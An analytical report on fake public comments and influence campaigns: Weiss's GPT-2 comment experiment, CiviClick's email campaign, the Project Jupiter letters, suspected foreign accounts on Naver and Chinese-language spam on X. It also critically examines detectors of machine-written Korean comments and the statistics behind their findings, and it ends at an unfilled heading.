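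Weiss chose a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in other states. He then picked 1,001 coherent and relevant comments from about 2,000 that the model generated. A program submitted them over four days in October 2019, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. When the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

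He then asked 108 people to sort a random sample of the comments into human and machine. All had passed a short test with obvious examples. On average they got 49.63% right, about the same as tossing a coin. The details are worse than the average suggests:

| | Readers answered "human" | Readers answered "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written comments | 69% | 31% |
| Other comments | 67% | 33% |

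Readers were slightly more likely to suspect that a machine had written the real comments than the generated ones. Some of the real comments contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]", probably left over from an advocacy group's form. Readers mistook this sign of organised commenting for a sign of machine writing.

The task was hard partly because Weiss had discarded the weaker half of the comments he reviewed, all the samples were short, and readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. Agency staff with more time might have done better in 2019. Extra time would matter little now, because current models write far better than GPT-2 and nobody needs to remove nonsensical comments by hand. The experiment does not settle whether software can do what those readers could not.

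The server's records were much more informative than the text of the comments. The first 897 comments came from a single IP address at Weiss's university over about 75 hours, or one every five minutes, day and night. By the time the site, or a company that delivered its pages, blocked that address, 90% of the comments had arrived, and the rest got through from other addresses. Anyone counting submissions per address would have noticed on the first day.

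### Gas appliances in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item usually attracts a handful.

The emails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The Los Angeles Times found this through public records requests, according to its article *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* in Government Technology. By then, Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had already taken credit for the campaign, including in a sponsored article on a trade website, and CiviClick's chief executive had talked about the numbers. Consultants need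 to advertise to new clients, so they have a reason to reveal campaigns that the people named in the comments might never find out about.

The volume of comments had already made the agency's staff suspicious. Its cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent their messages, and three knew nothing about theirs.

Three of the five replies indicated unauthorised messages, but the sample is tiny. Even if the five were a random selection, the true share of unauthorised messages could plausibly be anything from about 15% to 95%, and people annoyed to find an email in their name may be more likely to reply. The agency said it had too few answers to draw a conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people in the region, so 20,000 messages would need a response rate of about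 4%, which is not implausible.

The role of AI is also unclear. CiviClick offers a tool that helps write individual letters instead of identical ones, but The Times could not establish how the campaign had used it. A search for duplicates would miss letters that software had worded differently for each sender, even if every sender had agreed to theirs. In 2017, comments with the same structure but varied wording were suspicious because an honest campaign had little need to disguise its form letter. Such variation is much weaker evidence of intent once ordinary advocacy software advertises it as a feature.

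Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Other pressures may also have mattered, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and opposition from almost 40 local governments.

The agency's check has become the usual one. CleanTechnica (2026) reported similar allegations against CiviClick in disputes over gas projects in North Carolina, where local officials said constituents had denied sending the messages. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that plans for energy projects and green regulations had drawn large numbers of comments, often produced with the help of automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. But some consultations have attracted hardly any AI-written comments. In the Technology Policy Institute's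 *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a machine-text detector classified 131 of 144 comments in two recent FCC proceedings as fully human. These were technical consultations that drew mostly companies and trade groups, which have no reason to pose as large numbers of individuals.

### A data centre in New Mexico

A 2026 case shows how much an agency's records can add, though nobody has alleged that AI wrote the comments. In June, residents of New Mexico's three largest cities said that letters in their names supported Project Jupiter, a planned data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Canvassers for the project had approached them. Several elected officials then reported the same thing, and state attorney general Raúl Torrez opened an investigation in July.

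In October Torrez published an analysis of all 17,419 comments on the project's air quality permit, which Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, summarised. The patterns mean little without the complaints, because most of them have a possible innocent explanation:

| Comments | Where they came from | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
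| 10,000 to 10,600 copies of one letter in favour | About 9,000 IP addresses, mostly one comment each | Supporters used the form on the project's website |
| About 4,700, mostly against | 17 IP addresses | A group collected comments and submitted them together |
| 22 in the names of officials, local governments and organisations | One computer | Hard to find, since several officials deny any part in them |

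Counting comments per address would have flagged the opponents, who averaged 276 each, but almost none of the supporters. However, most of the letters in favour listed out-of-state phone numbers, which the portal did not require, and many matched a list of supporters connected with the project's website. Torrez concluded that a "substantial share" did not come from members of the public acting on their own. He also wrote that his letter did not establish who was responsible for any comment, and he asked the developers and their contractors to preserve their records. Like James, he needs internal company documents to investigate further.

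Agencies could avoid some of this work by checking identities when a comment arrives. Weiss recommended sending each commenter a code by email or phone. Slides from the State of Oklahoma in 2025 also list verified email addresses and monitoring for sudden spurts of submissions. According to the slides, more certainty means less access. A code would stop a stranger from using someone's real address without their knowledge. Weiss concedes that a well-funded operator could acquire any number of addresses, but investigators could follow the trail this left.

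A California bill signed in July 2026 prohibits organisations that employ lobbyists from using a person's name without permission in messages to state officials, or from creating a false impression of public support, according to the California State Assembly. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reports that a separate state law excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" under several laws on public participation. The ban on using names without permission will be easier to enforce, since the person named can testify. To apply the AI rule, an agency has to know whether a system or a person sent the comment, and a resident who drafts a letter with a chatbot still counts as a person.

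If a language model had written all the fake comments to the FCC, Kao would probably not have found a shared sentence template. People whose names were stolen would still have complained, and the lead generators would still have been unable to show James's investigators genuine consent.

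## Suspected foreign accounts in Naver comments, 2006–2025

In the FCC case, investigators could ask people whether they had written the comments under their names. Naver shows only partly masked usernames, so outsiders who suspect foreign interference there have to judge accounts by what they post. In the largest attempt so far, Kim and colleagues from KAIST and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy searched almost twenty years of Naver comments and flagged 23,998 accounts.

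They refer to the suspected country only as a "major neighboring state", but details such as its dispute with South Korea over THAAD, an American missile-defence system, leave little doubt that they mean China.

### From 70 accounts to four million

The search began with the 70 accounts that the state-linked Institute for National Security Strategy published in 2024. From these seeds, Kim and colleagues collected comments in three steps:

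1. They downloaded everything the seeds had written, which came to 356,378 comments on 262,875 articles.
2. They added all the comments of the 3,703 users who followed a seed or whom a seed followed.
3. They added every comment under the 262,875 articles, whoever wrote it.

Without duplicates, this gave 112,658,554 comments by 4,047,831 users, dated from April 2006 to March 2025.

Nearly all of these users entered through the third step, so most of them are in the data only because they once commented on the same article as a seed. That is very weak evidence of a connection, because ordinary partisans gather on the same articles without anyone organising them. *Network analysis reveals news press landscape and asymmetric user polarization*, which covers 36 million Naver comments from the 2022 presidential election period, describes two opposed political camps and echo chambers in the networks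 of people who comment on the same articles.

The 70 seed accounts are also weaker ground truth than the court's list of NIS accounts, which came from the agents' own emails and software. Kim and colleagues describe the seeds as accounts that persistently promoted narratives in line with foreign interests, which is a judgement about content. They also take the seeds' average of 5,091 comments each as a sign of sustained effort and possibly automation. But over five years, that is fewer than three comments a day, which many people could write by hand.

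The results that follow depend on this one list, because the detector learned to find accounts that resemble the ones the institute had noticed. A second list of suspected accounts would make a good test. *Research accuses suspected China accounts of manipulating online opinion on Korean industries* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that two professors identified 77 suspected Chinese accounts on Naver that disparaged Korean cars, chips, batteries and smartphones, partly from wording that seemed translated from Chinese. Kim and colleagues do not report testing their detector on these accounts.

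### Three questions about each comment

Three of the researchers labelled 1,500 comments by hand, 825 from the seeds and 675 from other users under the same articles. For each comment they saw the username, the article's title and Naver's region marker. They answered three questions:

- Does the author seem to come from the suspected state?
- Does the comment express a moral emotion, either condemnation (anger, disgust, contempt) or praise (admiration)?
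- Which country is the emotion about?

A comment counted as a "troll" comment only if its author seemed foreign and the comment either praised the neighbouring state or one of its partners, such as Russia, or condemned South Korea or one of the neighbouring state's rivals, such as the US.

The researchers kept the 1,452 comments on which a majority agreed and used 300 of them to fine-tune (further train) GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4.1 then labelled about 50,000 more comments, which were used to train a much smaller model that could label all 112 million at low cost, a technique called knowledge distillation. On 1,000 hand-labelled test comments, the small model scored 0.93 out of 1 for the troll label on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of real cases found.

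### From comments to accounts

A second model assessed whole accounts using 24 features. Fourteen were averages of the first model's outputs, and the other ten measured behaviour, such as how often an account repeated itself, how many likes it received and whether it followed any seeds.

To train this model, Kim and colleagues needed accounts that were definitely innocent. They read 20 comments by each of 100 random users from the shared articles and kept the 81 users for whom all three researchers agreed that no comment met the troll criteria. They then used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on accounts left out of its training. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.94, which corresponds to eight or nine mistakes among the 70 seeds and 81 innocent users.

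The model then flagged 25,381 of the four million users. Kim and colleagues removed 1,383 who had no troll comments, which left 23,998, or 0.59% of all users.

This test is much easier than the task the model went on to do. It excludes the 19 users about whom the researchers had any doubt, although similar users may make up close to a fifth of the commenters in the data and are the ones a detector is likely to get wrong. The test group is also far too small to measure accurately how often the model wrongly flags innocent users. If the model wrongly flagged one innocent user in 200, it would still have about a two-in-three chance of making no mistakes among 81 innocent users (0.995⁸¹ ≈ 0.67). Among four million, it would wrongly flag about 20,000, so fewer than 4,000 of the 23,998 suspects would be correctly flagged. The actual error rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that.

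Reading a random sample of a few hundred flagged accounts would have helped, though the readers would still have lacked independent evidence of who ran them. Kim and colleagues compared the groups statistically instead:

| Average share of an account's comments that the model labelled as | Flagged accounts | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| By a suspected foreign author | 81.25% | 31.24% |
| Troll comments | 67.19% | 22.35% |
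| Condemning South Korea | 57.16% | 18.21% |
| Praising the neighbouring state | 1.11% | 0.40% |

The differences are large, but the account model used these same labels to flag accounts, so the differences are weak evidence that it flagged the right ones.

In the right-hand column, the comment model flagged almost a third of an ordinary user's comments as probably written by foreigners. Bu's *Naver "Overseas Comment Contribution Minimal"... Refuting Public Opinion Manipulation Allegations* gives Naver's own figures for one day in 2020, when 2.6% of all comments came from abroad and 0.41% from China. One day's total and an average per user over many years aren't strictly comparable, but a twelvefold gap is hard to explain without many false positives. A likely cause is that 43% of the comments in the training data were labeled foreign. The account model corrects for some of this, because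 it tests whether a user scores much higher than others.

The account model's most influential feature, whether a user follows any seeds, has a similar problem. Naver has only let users follow commenters since April 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Revamps News Service... Protecting Users and Delivering Accurate Articles*, so accounts that fell silent before then could not have followed anyone. Only 986 of the flagged accounts (4%) had a follow link to a seed in either direction. The model had to classify the other 96% without the evidence that had helped it most in training.

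The best independent evidence is timing, which the model did not use directly. Kim and colleagues compared how each group's daily activity rose and fell over the years. The flagged accounts had a correlation of 0.81 with the seeds, against 0.65 for other users, where 1 means that two groups move in perfect step. This suggests that the flagged accounts have something in common with the seeds, which could be an employer or just an interest in the same political news.

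### What the flagged accounts wrote

Condemnation of South Korea dominated the troll comments throughout the period. In 2018, the peak year, the flagged accounts and seeds together posted 675,107 comments condemning South Korea and 10,345 praising the neighbouring state. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a strategy to stir up conflict within South Korea rather than openly promote foreign interests.

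Their own figures for ordinary users weaken this interpretation. The ratio of comments condemning South Korea to comments praising China was about 50 to 1 for flagged accounts and about 45 to 1 for other users. People who comment on Korean news mostly complain about Korea, and very few praise China. A foreign campaign might well exploit this, but the same imbalance would appear if every flagged account belonged to an angry Korean.

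The finding about politicians has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues listed the most frequent targets of condemning comments that had likes and no dislikes, and seven of the top ten were political figures. Among liberals, Moon Jae-in appeared 16,651 times and Lee Jae-myung 13,522 times, while the conservative Yoon Suk-yeol appeared 9,887 times. The sitting president was among the top ten targets in every administration. This pattern could come from a campaign to deepen division, whoever wins, or from ordinary users on each side insulting the other's leaders. The comments were not necessarily prominent either, since one like and no dislikes was enough for a comment to be included.

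The finding that got the most attention was a rise in newly active suspected accounts around elections. *KAIST study flags 24,000 online accounts suspected of foreign-linked influence* (Nam, 2026) reported that an average of 34.2 became newly active each week in election periods, up about 51% from 22.6. The study defines these periods as the 30 days before and after a major vote. The number of new ordinary users also rose, by 24%, so a fairer measure is the share of newcomers whom the model flagged. That share rose from 0.82% to 0.91%, a relative increase of 11%.

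Even this smaller increase could have an innocent explanation. *Disproportionate Voices* found that the most active 10% of Naver commenters wrote half of all comments, that frequent commenters were more hostile, and that participation became more unequal during presidential elections. People who arrive at election time are probably angrier about politics than those who arrive in quiet months, so a detector based on anger about Korea would flag more of them.

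### If the region marker is wrong

The three researchers agreed almost perfectly about which commenters seemed foreign, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.994, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For moral emotion, alpha was only 0.512. Kim and colleagues explain the difference by the region marker, which was visible on the screen. Because all three researchers read the same marker, their agreement does not show that it was correct.

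The marker records where a connection seems to come from, not who is writing. It would show China for a Korean exchange student in Shanghai and Korea for a foreign operative in Seoul. People can also route their connection through another country. Naver said in 2020 that its internal analysis had found few commenters who did so, but it could only count the cases it recognised.

Foreign-sounding language used to be a useful second clue. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026), in *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance*, Chinese military researchers have long admitted that poor language skills and cultural knowledge hold back their influence work, and language models now solve both problems cheaply. If a comment has a Korean marker and reads like native Korean, little of the evidence remains:

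| Evidence | What would be left |
|---|---|
| Region marker | Nothing, since it shows South Korea |
| Foreign expressions, grammar and usernames | Probably nothing |
| Repeated comments | Nothing, if the model rewords each one |
| Anger at Korea and its politicians | All of it, but ordinary Koreans share it |
| Follow links to known accounts | Some, if the operators still link their accounts |

The study's first condition for a troll comment is a foreign author, so such a comment could not count as one. Without that condition, the definition would describe any Korean who is angry with the government.

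Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and a smaller version of it rewrite the 1,000 test comments in the style of a native Korean commenter. The new versions shared almost no wording with the originals, but the comment model's average score across labels was between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 on the originals. This is good evidence that the model recognises emotions and targets rather than memorised phrases. But the study describes no change to the usernames or region markers, so the model could probably still read the author's location. The study lacks a test of how accurately the model applies the foreign label when the marker is hidden. XDAC, a detector of machine-written Korean comments, might recognise the rewritten text as synthetic, but it could not tell where the author was.

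The study also argues that an operator who evaded the detector would reach fewer readers. Comments condemning Korea attract likes, and likes move a comment up the page, so toning down the anger would make a comment less visible. That may be true, but an operator can avoid looking foreign without toning down the anger. The loss of readers would also be smaller now than when the data ended, because Naver limited comment sorting to newest first in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Introduce "Malicious Comment Index"*.

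### What Naver lets outsiders see

Kim and colleagues did all this without any help from Naver. Anyone can see a commenter's region marker, lists of followers and followed accounts, and comment history. The history also shows what share of their comments the user has recently deleted, but not the deleted comments themselves, as Lee reported when Naver opened the histories in 2020. A free program, documented in Park's *Package ‘N2H4’* (2024), downloads the comments under an article or in a commenter's history. *Disproportionate Voices* used it to collect its data.

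The login and click logs used in the Druking case remain out of reach.

Kim and colleagues have released their 112 million comments with usernames partly masked, so another team could check the findings by starting from different seeds or hiding the region marker. Their study also includes the figures for ordinary users that weaken its main conclusions. If Naver had done the same work privately and announced only that it had found 24,000 foreign accounts, nobody could have raised these objections.

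Fewer of these comments may be available in future. Naver removed comments from beneath political articles before the June 2026 elections, but this was meant to be temporary, and verified users could still post up to three comments per article on the page that remained (Design Compass, *Naver suspends comments on political articles during election season*, 2026). Since 23 April 2026, however, Naver has closed the comments on any article where its AI filter finds too many malicious ones (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments*). This spares readers a lot of abuse, but researchers will have fewer comments to study on the articles where campaigns are most likely.

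### Residents and migrants

One of the study's examples shows how its criteria could flag an ordinary user by mistake. Under an article about a Korean-American pop singer, a user says they belong to an ethnic minority of the neighbouring state and live in Japan, praises that state's economy and insults Koreans who "only" listen to Americans. The comment meets all three criteria, but the user says openly where they come from, while astroturfing depends on hiding who is speaking. The comment could come from a propagandist, or from someone who is proud of their country and annoyed by a headline.

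Such mistakes matter because the subject is politically charged. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that Yoon partly justified his December 2024 declaration of martial law with claims of Chinese election interference, which both China and the United States rejected. Beauchamp-Mustafaga judges that Chinese influence activity in South Korea has so far been limited in scale and effect, but he expects more of it.

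A bill introduced in February 2026 would make large online services display each user's country of access and whether they had disguised it, according to Digital Policy Alert. That would make the marker harder to evade. Open Net Korea (2025), a digital rights group, opposed a similar bill because services would have to track and publish every user's location. It also objected to a proposal to bar foreign nationals from commenting on politics, because foreign residents pay taxes and live under Korean law (Open Net Korea).

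Kim and colleagues kept unmasked names out of the public data and gave the full list only to Naver and the institute that had published the seeds. According to Nam, they warned that the results do not prove that any government ran the accounts. KAIST said in its announcement that the tool should support expert reviewers and not block accounts indiscriminately. Supporting reviewers is the only defensible use, because the tool's precision is unknown. A reviewer at Naver could compare the flagged accounts' login records. Finding a few hundred accounts that shared devices would be much better evidence than finding 24,000 with similar opinions.

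### Chinese-language spam on Japanese X

Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues started from behaviour instead of a list of suspects in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, a study of X published in October 2026. They analysed posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. Many of the accounts wrote in Chinese, which the researchers recognised by the lack of kana, the phonetic characters that Japanese mixes with Chinese ones. They ignored accounts with fewer than 13 posts, because short Japanese texts can also lack kana.

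The researchers then removed emoji, links, spaces and similar decoration from the posts and looked for repeated wording. The most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the clean-up. A text counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if at least half its posts were such texts.

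The method flagged 734,173 accounts, 69% of the Chinese-language accounts in the stream. Over a single month, it flagged 63% of Chinese-language accounts and 10.7% of Japanese-language ones. The coordinated accounts were typically active for less than two days and were often created seconds apart.

X had suspended 96.8% of them by the time Ichikawa and colleagues checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. They don't treat the suspensions as ground truth, because X does not publish its reasons, but the suspensions are an outside check that the Naver study lacks.

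Political claims made up only 0.038% of the coordinated posts, or about 190,000 out of 495 million. Most of the rest were money-making offers, good wishes or meaningless text. A large surge in November 2024 came five days after X changed its rules on paying users for engagement, and the coordinated accounts' posts mentioned the payment scheme seven times as often as those of other Chinese-language users. The surge also came two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, which could suggest an attempt to bury the news, but only 3 of about 207,500 coordinated posts with text in that period mentioned the attack.

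The two studies looked for different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about what suspicious accounts in the region are doing. Kim and colleagues started with political accounts and counted only comments that condemned or praised a country, so their results were bound to be political. Ichikawa and colleagues looked for repetition, which spammers produce in huge amounts, and left out accounts that post mainly in Japanese, which a campaign aimed at Japanese voters would use. They also acknowledge that their method misses campaigns that use AI to vary the wording. Neither study can show how much of the manipulation is political, but the X study shows that large numbers of coordinated accounts from one language community can have nothing to do with a government.

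If a language model had written every comment on Naver, the follow lists and region markers would still have existed, but the foreign phrases and repeated sentences probably would not have. On X, the repeated texts that identified the accounts would have been missing, but the accounts created seconds apart would still have been detectable.

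## Detectors of machine-written Korean comments

A language model can remove the foreign phrases and repeated sentences that exposed earlier campaigns, but it may leave patterns of its own, which machine-text detectors look for. Several Korean teams have built such detectors since 2025, and two report test scores above 98%. It is much less clear how many of the real comments the detectors flagged were written by a model.

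### Why comments are hard to classify

Developers have built most detectors for long English texts. A common type uses a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because a model tends to pick likelier words than a person would. Any single word may be predictable by chance, so the detector averages over the whole text. This works badly for comments because they are short. According to *XDAC* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the average Korean news comment has 51 characters, or 11 words, while the commercial detector GPTZero normally requires at least 250 characters. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so a score based on 11 words is about six times as noisy as one based on 400.

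Comments are also full of slang, irregular spacing and strings of ㅋ, the Korean "haha", which most detectors were not trained on. One English detector that Go and colleagues tested classified every human comment as machine-written.

People don't identify machine-written comments well either. Four adults rated 210 comments alongside their articles. They judged 67% of the machine-written comments to be human, compared with only 73% of the human-written ones. They also found the machine-written comments more fluent (71% against 45%).

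Another difficulty is that nobody has a list of comments on Korean news sites known to have come from a model, so researchers have to generate the machine comments themselves. They therefore train detectors on their own imitation of a campaign.

### XDAC and the keyboard habits of Korean commenters

Go and colleagues collected 1.3 million comments on 135,000 news articles from 2022 as their human sample. They stopped before ChatGPT came out that November, so very few of the comments can have come from a chatbot. For comparison, they had 14 language models write about a million comments in informal language and a wide range of moods. The models included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and Naver's HyperCLOVA X. Safety filters or other failures stopped 11.8% of the requests.

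The researchers trained preliminary classifiers on both sets and then used explainable AI, a group of techniques for tracing which parts of an input influenced a decision. Many of the differences were in things people do at a keyboard almost without thinking:

| Share of comments with | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| A line break | 10.2% | 0.001% |
| A double space | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| The same character at least twice in a row | 51.7% | 11.6% |
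| The same character at least four times in a row | 8.2% | 0.09% |

The prompts asked for emoji, but the models mostly chose ones common worldwide, whereas Korean commenters typed single Korean letters such as ㅋ for laughter and ㅠ for tears. The models also overused stock phrases such as "it seems that".

Standard language software discards much of this evidence. It treats a line break as just a gap between words and may turn an unusual run of characters into "unknown". XDAC preserves both, encoding five ㅋs in a row as "ㅋ, five times" and giving spaces and line breaks their own symbols. When the researchers removed these codes and the list of characteristic phrases, the F1 score fell from 98.5% to 95.3%.

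They tested XDAC and its rivals on 10,000 comments, half of them human:

| Method | Machine comments caught | Human comments wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ChatGPT detector | 99.9% | 100% | 67.8% |
| GPTZero | 53.5% | 39.1% | 41.7% |
| Best statistical method without training | 73.2% | 17.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o after seeing 100 examples | 51.5% | 3.1% | 66.7% |
| Plain classifier on a Korean language model | 92.1% | 1.2% | 95.3% |
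| XDAC | 99.3% | 2.6% | 98.5% |

When half the comments in a test are machine-written, a program that flags every comment gets an F1 of 66.7%, because it finds all the machine comments with a precision of 50%. The English detector's 67.8% is barely better than that. XDAC scored much higher, and its F1 was still 94.1% on comments of fewer than six words, but it wrongly flagged about twice as many human comments as the plain classifier did.

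A version of GPT-4o trained further on 400,000 comments did almost as well as XDAC, with an F1 of 98.2%, but it processed only one comment every five seconds. At that speed, it would take about ten months to process the 5.24 million Naver comments that XDAC processed in three and a half hours.

What XDAC has learned to recognise is less certain, because the human and machine comments in its data differ in more than authorship. In the sample that the four adults rated, 78% of the human comments were negative, compared with 38% of the machine ones. The phrases that marked a comment as human included "Democratic Party" and "member of the National Assembly", which reflect the subject more than the writing style. XDAC may have learned in part to treat angry political comments as human. If so, it would be weakest on the comments that a political campaign would want to post.

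Go and colleagues also tried simple disguises on the machine comments. XDAC's accuracy stayed above 96% against one disguise and dropped against another. The second disguise reduced the plain classifier's accuracy far more, and that classifier then missed nearly every machine comment.

A second part of XDAC tries to name the model that wrote a comment. It scored 84.3% for choosing the right model family out of seven, such as GPT or Claude, but only 74.0% for naming the exact model. It can name only 14 models, none newer than 2024. Even a correct name is weak evidence that two comments belong to the same campaign, because millions of people use the same few chatbots.

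### What the 27,029 flagged comments are worth

Go and colleagues ran XDAC on 5.24 million Naver comments from January 2023 to August 2024. It flagged 108,132, or 2.1%. The researchers kept the highest-scoring quarter, 27,029 comments, as likely machine-written.

In the test, XDAC wrongly flagged 2.6% of the human comments, which were written before ChatGPT. At that error rate, it would have flagged about 136,000 of the 5.24 million Naver comments, which were written after ChatGPT, even if people had written all of them. It actually flagged fewer. The comparison is rough, because the Naver comments may have been easier to classify or the researchers may have used a different threshold. There could still be thousands of machine-written comments among the 5.24 million, but the total number of flags is no evidence of them.

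Keeping only the top quarter of scores doesn't help much either, since any list has a top quarter. The highest-scoring comments probably include fewer mistakes, but finding out how many fewer would require counting the human comments from 2022 that score equally high. Go and colleagues point out that the flagged comments share the language patterns of known machine comments, but XDAC flagged them because of those patterns, so the similarity is not independent evidence.

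The researchers' grouping of the flags by user is more promising, and it turned up accounts that they suspect of using language models extensively. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human comments at random, only about one in 730,000 accounts with 20 comments each would collect five or more false flags. But real errors are not random, and a retired teacher who writes in full sentences and never types ㅋㅋㅋ could be flagged repeatedly. Naver, which acknowledged the findings when the researchers reported them, could distinguish the teacher from a campaign by checking login records.

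The researchers also expect a deterrent effect like that of sobriety checkpoints or security cameras, according to Asia Business Daily's *Opinion Manipulation with AI?* (2025). But cameras deter people because the footage can identify a culprit, which an XDAC score cannot do.

### Spacing and commas

The same conference in July 2025 also heard from a team that studied longer Korean texts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KatFishNet*, released the first public dataset for detecting machine-written Korean, with texts by people and by four models in three genres. They looked at three features:

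- **Spacing.** Korean rules on where to put spaces are fairly flexible, so people vary.
- **Parts of speech.** This measures how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other word types are.
- **Commas.** Korean uses fewer of them than English.

Their detector's AUC averaged almost 20% higher than that of the best earlier method. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For example, if three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in seven of the nine possible machine-human pairs, so the AUC is about 78%.

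These features suit essays better than comments, because an 11-word comment may contain no commas and has few spaces to compare.

*Unsupervised Detection of LLM-Generated Text in Korean Using Syntactic and Semantic Cues* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no training. It measures how closely a text's words are connected and how closely the text resembles a version regenerated by a language model. It reached an F1 of up to 96.3% across news, paper abstracts and essays. It might adapt more easily to new models than XDAC, which was trained on text from 14 specific ones, but it was not tested on comments.

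### Machine comments in the 2025 presidential election

*A Case Study on AI Comment Detection Based on Large Language Models*, published in October 2025, describes a detector trained on Naver comments from the 2022 presidential campaign and on comments that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated for the study. The detector was more than 99% accurate in testing. It classified between 1.46% and 3.80% of comments from the 2025 campaign as machine-written. The study concludes that artificial intervention took place and that these figures are probably a minimum.

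The figures are a minimum only if the detector missed more machine comments than it wrongly flagged human ones. The share it flagged has two parts:

share flagged = machine share × catch rate + human share × false positive rate

If the detector catches 99% of machine comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, roughly as 99% accuracy suggests, the true machine share can be estimated from the share flagged. If 1.46% of comments were flagged, the true share would be (1.46 − 1) ÷ (99 − 1), or about 0.5%. For 3.80%, it would be about 2.9%. On these assumptions, both published figures are too high.

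The researchers could still be right, because a real campaign may have used models other than the two in the training data, and the detector may have missed many of its comments. If 2% of all comments were machine-written and the detector missed half of them, the flagged share would be an underestimate as long as the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about 1% of human comments. If it missed only a tenth, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.2%, which an accuracy of "over 99%" does not guarantee.

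The accuracy figure also comes from 2022, and the topics people write about change in three years. The commenters may have changed too. Asia Business Daily's *Naver News Political Comments Drop by Over 60%* (2025) reports that Naver's political articles received 3,315,747 comments during the official 2025 campaign, down 62% from the previous campaign. If the people who stayed write differently from those who left, the detector's error rate could have risen or fallen.

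For scale, 1.46% to 3.80% of the same total would be about 48,000 to 126,000 comments, although that total isn't the study's own sample. A false positive rate of 1% would account for about 33,000 of the flagged comments.

### KoLING: what is left without the easy clues

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, suspected that Korean detectors owed much of their success to superficial differences in the test data. If the machine texts in a dataset are longer or contain more commas, a detector can do well by measuring length or counting commas. In October 2026 they presented KoLING, a benchmark of about 50,900 items made from student essays, computer science abstracts and newspaper editorials.

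For KoLING, each model received the same starting point as the human author, such as the headline of an editorial, so that the subject would not reveal which text was machine-written. The human and machine texts were matched in length and punctuation. KoLING also contains human texts that a model has proofread, polished or paraphrased, because people use models more often to revise their own writing than to write from scratch.

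Kim and Lee compared 15 detectors, including their own, KoLingProbe. They measured each detector's AUC and how many machine-written texts it caught while wrongly flagging only 1% of human texts. The limit is strict because false accusations do harm.

| Detector | AUC | Caught, text that a model edited | Caught, text that a model wrote | Caught, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDAC | 63.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
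| KatFishNet | 63.8% | 1.2% | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| KoLingProbe | 81.1% | 10.1% | 56.3% | 33.2% |

XDAC did better than guessing on AUC but caught nothing, so it must have given some human texts in KoLING scores as high as those of the highest-scoring machine texts. The same thing happens in the example with six texts if the top human score is 0.95 instead of 0.7. The machine text then scores higher in six of the nine pairs, an AUC of 67%. But any threshold that flags none of the human texts has to be above 0.95, and no machine text scores that high.

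XDAC learned from comments of at most 280 characters, and Kim and Lee did not retrain it for KoLING, whose human texts average between 407 and 1,068 characters depending on the genre. Editorial writers also don't use typed laughter such as ㅋㅋㅋ. When Kim and Lee ran XDAC on the KatFishNet dataset, where the length and comma clues were still present, its AUC was almost the same (63.6%). The change of genre therefore probably explains much of XDAC's failure, and the result is weak evidence of how well it works on Naver comments. But it does show that a detector can score 98.5% in one setting and fail in another. KatFishNet's detector relied more directly on easy clues. Its AUC fell from 80.6% to 67.7% when Kim and Lee matched the texts in its own dataset for length and number of commas.

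KoLingProbe uses 47 features of Korean at five levels, from pronunciation to politeness. One feature is spelling by sound. A student may write the word for "success rate" as 성공율, which is closer to its pronunciation, while a model writes the correct 성공률. A small classifier judges each level separately, and another combines the five results. The strongest level on its own was morphology, which covers word endings, particles and spacing.

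Even so, KoLingProbe missed two thirds of the texts at the strict limit. It caught 98.5% of the editorials that a model had written but none of those that a model had only edited. Across detectors, light proofreading was the hardest kind of editing to spot because it leaves most of the person's wording unchanged. Some of these percentages are uncertain because the test sets are small; the one for machine-written abstracts has only 79 items.

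Many of the 47 features, such as the variety of sentence lengths, need several sentences to measure, but a comment often has only one or two. Nobody has yet built a benchmark like KoLING for comments, so it is unknown how XDAC would perform if the line breaks and repeated characters it relies on were removed.

### The base-rate problem

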